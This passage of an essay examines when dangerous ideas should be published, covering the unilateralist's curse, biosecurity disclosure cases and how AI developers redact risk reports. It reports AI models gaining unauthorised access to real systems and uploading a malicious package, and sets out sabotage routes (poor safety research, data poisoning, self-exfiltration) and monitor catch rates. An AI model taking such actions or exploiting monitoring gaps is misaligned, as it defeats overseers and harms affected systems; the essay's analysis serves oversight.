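Even on that question, people can often say where they disagree without revealing how to do anything. In the tournament, teams debating the milder question about engineered pathogens wrote that they disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus, and whether anyone who had one would use it successfully. Williams published both points, which are of no use to an attacker. On the extinction question too, the organisers could have asked for separate probabilities that someone tries, that the pathogen works, that it reaches isolated communities, and that the survivors fail to recover. Readers would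 then have known at which step the experts and superforecasters disagreed, and critics could have asked for evidence about that step alone.

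## Who should decide whether a dangerous idea is published?

The tournament's organisers could choose which reasons their forecasters wrote down, but nobody has that power over the people who write about how AI might kill humanity. A blogger who thinks of a method can post it within the hour, and so can anyone else who thinks of it.

### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why letting each person decide alone leads to too much publication. The unilateralist's curse arises when several people could each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement. Even if they all want the best for the world, some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them. The person who overestimates them most goes ahead, even if everyone else holds back.

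Suppose ten careful people have thought of the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65 per cent.

The risk of wrongly publishing an idea rises with the number of people who could each publish it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, people's errors in judging the value of publishing follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone would wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about half with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

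Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm, but they multiplied and became a major pest. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in their guide to sharing information about biological risks, give a later example from New Zealand. A rabbit disease began to spread there in 1997 after the government had refused to allow its use for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in.

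The curse should also affect what an author concludes from other people's silence. If he thinks of a method that nobody has published, he may be the first to think of it, or others may have thought of it and decided to say nothing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. Bostrom and colleagues think other physicists may well have done the same. When war broke out, Rotblat confided in fellow scientists because he feared a German bomb, and Bostrom's group credits him with triggering the British bomb project.

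### Talking, adjusting and deferring

It can help if the people who could publish a dangerous idea compare their reasons, but they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Discussion also works poorly when the information itself is dangerous, because everyone who joins has to learn it.

Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, an author can ask whether he would still publish if he knew that everyone else in his position had decided against it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person who is the only one able to publish should do so if she estimates the value of publishing to be above zero. If two people could publish, each should do so only if their estimate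 is at least 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1, which is as large as a typical error. However, real authors have to guess how many others there are, and they rarely have a numerical estimate to adjust.

People could also leave the decision to the group while keeping their own opinions. They might obey existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, act on how they think a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias towards publishing, although nobody would accept that rule. But laws differ between countries, so the most permissive country ends up deciding, and a vote among the people able to publish leaves out everyone else the decision would affect.

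A group can also make the opposite mistake and suppress something useful, when every member has the power to block publication. The table covers the same ten people, assuming that each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a useful warning too dangerous to publish.

| Rule | Chance that harmful information comes out | Chance that a useful warning never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 65% | Almost 0 |
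| One person decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Six of the ten must agree | About 0.01% | About 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0 | 65% |

Voting looks excellent here because the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same misleading article, they may all make the same mistake, and then each rule has the same 10 per cent chance of a bad result.

Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse needs a remedy. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that general conformity might not have improved history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses this concession in its reply. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people remember the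 rebels who turned out to be right, and that scientists need less encouragement to defy their peers than they once did because they now win prizes for originality. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent.

Ellsberg's case is a poor guide to whether someone should publish a method of mass killing. He told voters what their government was doing, and they could respond at the next election. Readers who learn of a method from a blog have no comparable way to make it harmless.

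### Three principles from biology

A better method would help whoever makes the decision. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) argues that people too often see the choice as one between openness and secrecy, when both can backfire. It proposes that researchers anticipate information hazards before they do the work, consider how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclose the results in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

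They judge how dangerous a piece of information is by comparing it to a piece of a puzzle. It matters less while many other pieces are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find matters most. They usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating the danger would do more harm than overestimating it.

Lewis and colleagues apply these ideas to three disputes, including one over a mousepox study. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that an altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary kind. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the report raised fears that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Another group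 at the same institution said the result was predictable, so nobody should have attempted the experiment. Some experts thought the paper did good, because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues say disclosure needed a stronger justification here, since the worst case would threaten civilisation.

In the second case, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known treatment. This also limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories finally examined the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, so withholding the sequence had helped prolong a false alarm.

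### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The third dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the media covered the story eagerly. By the time a committee considered publication, the idea was already public and only the details could still be withheld.

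The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what the journals *Science* and *Nature* should do with the papers. The board had no legal authority to stop publication or demand changes (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it advised unanimously that the journals publish the papers only if the key information needed to repeat the experiments was removed. The board wanted the world to know that the virus could evolve to spread between mammals, without giving anyone the instructions. Berns and Casadevall (2012), in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, explained that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication.

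In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, according to *One Study, Two Paths*, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication at a meeting at the World Health Organization. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented more data there, then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review the papers again.

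At the end of March the board unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less with the United States if it seemed to be withholding useful information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to an attacker and that existing surveillance was too slow to gain much from it.

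Redaction also had a practical problem. The board had wanted the missing details to reach people with a legitimate need for them, but no international system existed for doing this. Ken Berns, a board member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take on the job. So the board's original compromise, though it seemed sensible, was not really workable. The government accepted the new advice in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

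Within four months the board went from a unanimous vote for redaction to a two-thirds majority against it. One explanation is that all its members had relied on the same early drafts, which the scientists later clarified. Voting corrects for one member's odd judgement, but not for a false impression that all the members share. Even with better information, the 18 voting members disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper would help an attacker, so an author who asks only one expert should treat the answer with some caution.

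The board thought the review had come much too late. It wanted institutions to identify dangerous research before anyone had written a manuscript. The US government released a policy to do this in the same month as the second vote, and Epstein writes that the policy would have identified the bird flu experiments at the proposal stage.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. These microbes would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might have little defence against them. Some of the 38 had an interest in making such cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one before she studied the risks and changed direction.

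The group consulted other specialists privately before going public. The problem involves several sciences, and private review gave people in each a chance to find mistakes before newspapers reported the claim. If they had found a fatal mistake, the public would not have needed to hear the claim at all. The group then published a short article in *Science* together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts to create them, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

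Their decision to go public makes sense because the people most likely to build mirror bacteria were well-meaning researchers, and a private warning would have missed anyone who took up the subject later. Scientists had also discussed mirror life openly for years, so silence could not have kept the idea secret. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, which left time to agree not to do it and gave an attacker little to use immediately. The bird flu board, by contrast, was reviewing instructions for something that two laboratories had already done.

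One drawback of the publicity is that many people who had never heard of mirror bacteria now know that experts fear them. Nobody yet knows whether that has encouraged anyone to pursue them. The benefit is that any biologist can read the report and challenge its argument. Thorstad couldn't do that when biosecurity researchers refused to tell him what threat they had in mind.

People who warn about AI also fear that well-meaning developers will build something dangerous. But the thing they want nobody to build is the AI itself, which they can describe at length without describing a weapon.

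### Rules among AI safety researchers

Most written rules on secrecy in AI safety don't cover ideas about how AI could kill humanity. Conjecture is a London company that works on making AI safe, and its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out how it handles discoveries that could make AI more capable. The policy's five examples are all about training networks faster. It applies only to AI capabilities, so it gives employees no guidance on whether to post an idea for how AI could kill everyone.

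The policy's procedures could still be useful to other groups. Staff label every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to particular groups, such as another research organisation. A coordinator knows about every project. The first was Connor Leahy, who ran the company. Anyone may ask the coordinator, who must agree or justify refusing, to make a project secret. Staff who leak on purpose, including senior managers, lose their jobs. If an outsider asks directly, staff should admit that they are following a policy of withholding some things and explain why.

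The company justifies these rules by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, it is 74 per cent.

Making something public is much harder than making it secret. Every member of a private project must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and other well-known safety researchers as the outsiders. Asking them is a good safeguard against a company that wants to publish for its own advantage. But requiring everyone's agreement, as in the bottom row of the table above, often keeps a useful warning from being published. That may be acceptable for a trick that speeds up AI training, since the world can manage without it, but losing a warning about extinction would be far more serious.

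In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis proposed a broader rule on LessWrong. Researchers who learned something only from other safety researchers shouldn't pass it on if it would be dangerous to share under other people's understanding of AI risk, even if they disagree about the danger. One reader asked why he should defer to somebody who had nothing to do with the work, since almost any idea will seem dangerous to someone. The rule would protect people who share their ideas in confidence, but it would also let the most worried person stop everybody else from passing an idea on.

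*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a dissenting post from 2023, shares Conjecture's doubt about secrets but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it, and that nothing is very dangerous once everyone understands how it works. It concludes that anyone who knows that somebody else shares a dangerous secret should notify the government and then tell the world. The claim about danger is weak, because everyone could understand an engineered virus and still have no treatment for it. A secret that leaks after ten years has also given people ten years to prepare.

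### Turchin and Lewis on open discussion

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, has argued for a compromise: discuss strategy in public and keep technical details private. He thinks a public list of dangers helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need the full list, whereas an attacker needs the details of only one. Secrecy between groups also makes it hard to compare risks. Turchin believes that people overestimate the danger from asteroids because scientists discuss it freely, and underestimate biological risks because they don't. Before publishing a new idea, he would search for it online and privately ask a respected scientist whether it was dangerous. He also recommends that authors describe ways to prevent whatever they warn about.

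Gregory Lewis, the biotechnology paper's lead author, replied that the line between strategy and technical detail isn't that clear, because the first insight can be the hardest step. Pointing out that nobody is discussing a technology could also lead people to investigate it, even if the author gives no example of its misuse.

Lewis's main objection was that publicity adds little. In biology, the people who can reduce a particular risk are usually few and easy to identify, such as academics and officials. Telling them first gets most of the benefit and avoids most of the danger. Computer security researchers do something similar when they report a flaw privately and wait for a repair before publishing it. Lewis suggested having a clear purpose before disclosing anything hazardous, and distrusted vague purposes such as improving everyone's background knowledge. Turchin thanked him and said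 the exchange had made him more cautious.

Lewis makes the stronger case on biology. It is less clear that his advice applies to AI, though he suspected it would. Turchin pointed out that if nobody had discussed the dangers of AI publicly, Yudkowsky would not have campaigned and few people would have worked on the problem. A worldwide halt would also need a popular movement behind it, so the public needs to hear that AI may be dangerous. But Lewis's approach still suits any biological detail in an extinction scenario, because only a few specialists can do anything about a particular weakness in our defences against disease.

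Lewis and colleagues suggested that authors might hide dangerous implications behind jargon that only professionals understand. This method also works less well now, because chatbots can explain most jargon to anyone who asks.

### Questions to ask before publishing a scenario

These disputes suggest some questions for an author who has written an account of how AI could kill everyone.

- *Could people carry this out, or only a superintelligence?* If people could, the formula for added harm given earlier can help to show how much the details matter.
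- *Would it be new to an attacker who knows little?* An idea that bores a biologist may still be news to him.
- *Does the scenario supply a missing piece?* A detail matters more if it is the hardest part to work out, or if it can replace money, equipment or skill that attackers lack.
- *Will it still be harmless in ten years?* Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which seemed fairly safe to publish until it became cheap to make DNA to order.
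- *Who else could have published this, and why haven't they?* If several specialists probably know the idea and have kept quiet, the author should think harder before going ahead.
- *Who has tried to talk me out of it?* Readers who share the author's worries about AI may share his mistakes, so at least one should be a sceptic. One should also know the relevant science.
- *Would telling a few people do as much good?* A weakness in a vaccine programme is a matter for the people who run it.
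- *Is the scenario good enough to help?* Crawford and colleagues warn that a poor version of a good argument can lead people to dismiss better versions later.
- *What happens if I say nothing?* In 1972 a graduate student mentioned her laboratory's plan to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells, using a virus that causes tumours in animals. Other scientists raised dangers that her laboratory had not fully thought through.

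## How do AI developers redact risk evidence, and who checks?

AI companies know much more about AI than a blogger who thinks of a dangerous method, since the blogger usually knows only what readers could find out. They test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and they keep records of model misbehavior. Some also write assessments of how a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe. Parts of this material would help attackers or competitors, so companies publish an edited version or nothing.

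A company also has to look for incidents before it can record them. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The office of US Representative Greg Casar pointed out in a letter that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest case happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. To let other researchers build on its analysis, Anthropic has since published the transcript of the case that worried it most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

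### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It described nine routes, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use, poisoning the data that trains its successors, copying itself out of the company, and distorting the information that reaches a government's decision-makers. None of the nine involves a weapon. Each is an intermediate step that could make a disaster possible later, so the report covers how an AI might escape control, not how it would kill anyone.

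Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought the model was unreliable at long tasks, bad at hiding complex plans and unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text from the public version of the report. Some passages would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. Its technical employees, including the internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team that reviewed the report, could read the full text.

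The details Anthropic left in are more surprising. The public version describes how it monitored employees' use of Claude Code, its programming tool, which gave the model most of its chances to act inside the company. For more than 90 per cent of employees, an automated monitor checked a tenth of the code edits and commands. The monitor caught half of the simulated attacks in one test and 70 per cent in another. Most users also let the tool change code without approving each change. A misaligned AI would probably learn more from these figures than from the name of any weapon, and Tice and colleagues would consider keeping some material of this kind out of training data. But without the figures, outsiders couldn't have judged how good the monitoring was.

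### What METR saw and what it could not check

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report from outside. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and some of the evidence behind earlier safety decisions. Anthropic also asked METR to judge what kind of material had been redacted, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

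METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. It agreed that the missing details would plausibly help competitors, and thought publishing them would add little to transparency or safety, or even do harm. It asked Anthropic to summarise one set of redactions, which concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than the model before it. Readers of the public version can now see that METR received an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. METR considered this estimate and some details about the later model Opus 4.1 to be the only redacted material that affected its conclusions.

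METR could not directly verify that estimate, so it had to trust Anthropic on the most important redaction, and the public had to trust METR.

METR tried to check other answers by interviewing Anthropic employees who hadn't seen what the company had told METR. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR has acknowledged that it often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game the review.

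The review still exposed a significant mistake. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on this text as evidence that Opus 4 wasn't hiding plans. That evidence is weaker if training has penalised a model for revealing harmful thoughts, because the model may have learned not to write them down. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including one about this kind of training. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and blamed internal miscommunications that had become clear only because of METR's questions. The information was missing because the people writing the report didn't know it, not because anyone had redacted it.

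METR's earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant problems, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. One of the remaining significant problems was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought current systems might be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions. METR had read the full text, so the redactions didn't cause this gap. It still agreed that the overall risk was low.

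Anthropic checked METR's review before publication because the two organisations had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR understood the check as a way to prevent leaks, not as a right to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

### The rules since February 2026

The 2025 review was a pilot. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules on catastrophic risk, introduced regular Risk Reports in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months. It may redact material to comply with the law or to protect its intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, and says it may have other reasons. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It aims to add a short justification for each, but warns that these will often be very general.

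Anthropic must get an outside review in two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, asks for one, which may be public or private. The second is when a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The company's senior officers, its board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. A significantly redacted report on a less capable model therefore needs no outside review unless the Trust asks for one.

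When a review does take place, the reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The reviewers see everything except what the law prevents the company from sharing. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The policy also relies on employees to object if the public version misleads. Until July, every employee with ordinary clearance was supposed to receive the unredacted report. Now at least 200 people must receive it, and everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change is a reasonable security measure, but fewer people can now notice a bad redaction.

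METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the newer model Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the update and promised another if changes to the public report materially affected its opinions. Anthropic removed an entire appendix from the February report, and the contents list shows only "Appendix redacted" in its place.

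*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### The incident missing from the August report

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 corrected its February one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 outside contractors had used Claude models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The same setting had switched off the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered these contractors. An outside reviewer who compared the redacted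 and full versions of the February report could not have found the problem, because neither version covered the contractors.

Anthropic also asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review part of the August draft, with access to the company's internal messages, documents and code. In a 24-minute review, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for removing all mention of an incident that it ranked among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out.

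A review by the company's own product is a strange check, and the review began with an acknowledgment of the conflict of interest. But without it, the public might not have known how important the missing incident was. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to demand an outside review since April 2026 but didn't use it for this report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the Trust should at least demand one next time.

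### Whom a redaction protects

A company might hide an incident because a full description would show others how to make a model misbehave, or because the incident is embarrassing. Both reasons can apply to the same passage, and outsiders can't tell from the redaction which one led to it. The people who decide what to remove work for the company that the publicity would hurt.

Commercial secrets make it harder to judge whether a redaction is justified. A company benefits when its competitors don't learn how it trains its models. The public may benefit too, if publishing those methods would help other companies build dangerous systems sooner. MIRI, which had no product to sell, kept its research private partly for that reason. So a company's benefit from a redaction is not evidence that the redaction harms the public.

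It would help if companies gave a separate reason for each redaction, because "public safety" and "commercially sensitive" call for different remedies. A company can often describe a dangerous passage in general terms, as the Mythos 5 review suggested, and an outside reviewer who doesn't work for a competitor can usually read a passage safely if it is only commercially valuable. Reviewers should also report whether the missing text makes the risk look higher or lower than it does in the public version. METR came close to this in 2025 when it identified which redactions had affected its conclusions, without revealing any secrets.

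### Other companies and embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers need companies to cooperate, which affects what they publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a similar list of assumptions, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the compromises METR made in a pilot assessment of several developers. METR offered companies a "silent exit", which would let them drop out without public notice, and objected to redactions only when it had strong reasons. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

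METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. It may have had to compromise to get companies to take part at all. But if companies can leave without readers knowing, and those with the worst evidence are the most likely to leave, the companies that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company could look for problems that nobody had thought to put in a report, such as the missing filters on the contractors' conversations. The pledges are only weeks old, though, and outsiders should treat them as promises until the companies name the evaluators and publish the terms of their access.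 The most important terms are whether evaluators can look at records without asking first and whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's approval.

### What the law lets companies remove

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and limits what they can redact. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains that they may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company whose redaction left readers with a false impression might therefore violate this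 ban as well.

Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Martinez sees a conflict, because these summaries may contain business partners' secrets that the developer has promised by contract to keep.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state too. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share these reports with legislators and other government bodies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. From 2027 the Office must also publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies. The reporting deadline starts when a developer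 discovers an incident, so the law does little about one that goes unnoticed for three months.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on a regulator. Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office their safety plans and a report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary.

| Rules | What a developer may remove from the public version | Duty to explain redactions or keep the full version | Who sees more than the public |
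|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Material covered by legal duties, intellectual property, public safety or privacy; other reasons possible | Disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly | At least 200 employees, the board and the Trust; outside reviewers in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | Only what is necessary for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with the law | Describe and justify redactions; keep the full version for five years | State officials, through separate summaries and incident reports |
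| EU code of practice | Commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken safety measures | Keep records for at least ten years after a model's release | The AI Office, almost in full |

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger rule than California's. Its RAISE Act would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

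California's rule requires a company to keep the unredacted version, but the people best able to judge a redaction may never read it. Under the EU code, officials receive that version from the start, which is a better check on a company that redacts to protect itself, provided the officials have the expertise and time to read it.

### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A company can also prove that it had a document on a certain date without showing it to anyone. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code.

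1. The company writes the document and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole file and publishes the hash somewhere that records the date.
3. It keeps the file secret and unchanged.
4. When the danger has passed, it publishes the file, including the random characters.
5. Anyone can then calculate the hash again. If the two codes match, this is the file the company had on that date.

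The random characters stop people from guessing the secret from its hash. Suppose a company is worried about one of a thousand pathogens and publishes only the hash of its name. An outsider could hash all thousand names in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. If the company first adds 256 random bits, there are about 10^77 possible files for each name, far too many to try.

Anthropic used this method in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. Most of the flaws it had found hadn't been fixed, so describing them would have helped hackers. Anthropic published hashes of some of its write-ups and promised to release the write-ups once the software's owners had been able to fix the flaws.

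This works well for software because the secret has a natural end date. But a hash proves only that a file existed. The file could contain a mistake or a plan that wouldn't work, and outsiders can't tell until the company publishes it. Hashes for a few flaws also can't show how many others there are, so they can't confirm a total like the 10,000 critical flaws that The Next Web reports Anthropic's search found in a month.

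An author could also cheat by publishing hashes of 16 different predictions and later revealing only the one that came true. Readers should therefore count the hashes and expect the author to reveal the file behind each one.

A company could use the same technique for ordinary redactions, by printing a separate hash wherever it removes a passage. A regulator that asked for the full version four years later could then check that nobody had rewritten the passages. The hashes would cost almost nothing and would make California's five-year rule much easier to enforce, but they wouldn't show that the company had been right to remove the passages.

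Publishing a hash works much less well for a method of killing very large numbers of people than for a software flaw, because there may never be a repair that makes the method safe to publish. Anyone who posted the hash would be announcing that they had such a method, which might encourage others to look for it, and sceptics would not know when to expect proof. The author could privately show the file to an expert, who could confirm that it matched the hash and judge whether the method would work. Everyone else would then have to decide whether to trust the expert.

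## Can policymakers be convinced when key evidence is withheld?

Legislators often have to decide whether to believe an expert who has seen evidence they have not. The claim that AI helps novices make biological weapons first rested on private evidence of this kind and was later tested publicly. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much a tool improves someone's chance of causing harm compared with going without it. The claim is about human attackers, not a misaligned AI, but several extinction scenarios also rely on a pandemic.

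### What the Senate heard in July 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts on whether language models could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in such misuse require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. AI could already fill in some of these steps, he added, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

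He gave these findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a fuller private briefing. He said Anthropic had already briefed several officials and researchers, all of whom found the results disquieting. The summary was enough to worry his audience. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) describes concern from both Democrats and Republicans.

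Amodei was right not to list the steps, but his written testimony also left out facts that would have been useless to an attacker, such as how many people took part, how the experts judged the answers, and whether anyone had tried the same tasks with only the internet. A senator could have asked good questions about these without learning any biology.

He also said that AI might one day threaten humanity as a whole, but that he was emphasising biology because he thought the larger danger was too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily. He suggested working on more imminent risks first, as practice. The biological claim was therefore partly a substitute for the extinction argument, and senators might trust the larger warning less if the biological claim turned out to be exaggerated.

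### The missing control group

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn soon investigated the basis for the claim by following every citation about biological risk in a GovAI paper on whether developers should let anyone download highly capable models. 1a3orn thought good evidence would have to show both that AI supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of this information is what stops attackers. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

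1a3orn concluded that none of the citations provided good evidence. The best were Anthropic's statements, which were based on data nobody outside the company could see. Anthropic wrote that experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, but did not say whether they spent as long looking for it online. The rest of the evidence rested on one experiment without a control group, so readers could not tell whether a search engine would have done as well.

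An author of a later study with the same gap accepted that the study did not show that existing models made non-experts more dangerous, but defended its warning about future models. Other readers pointed out that GovAI's paper had never claimed that existing models were too risky to release. 1a3orn replied that the paper's factual claims were about models that might be far in the future, while its recommendations were about what to do now or soon.

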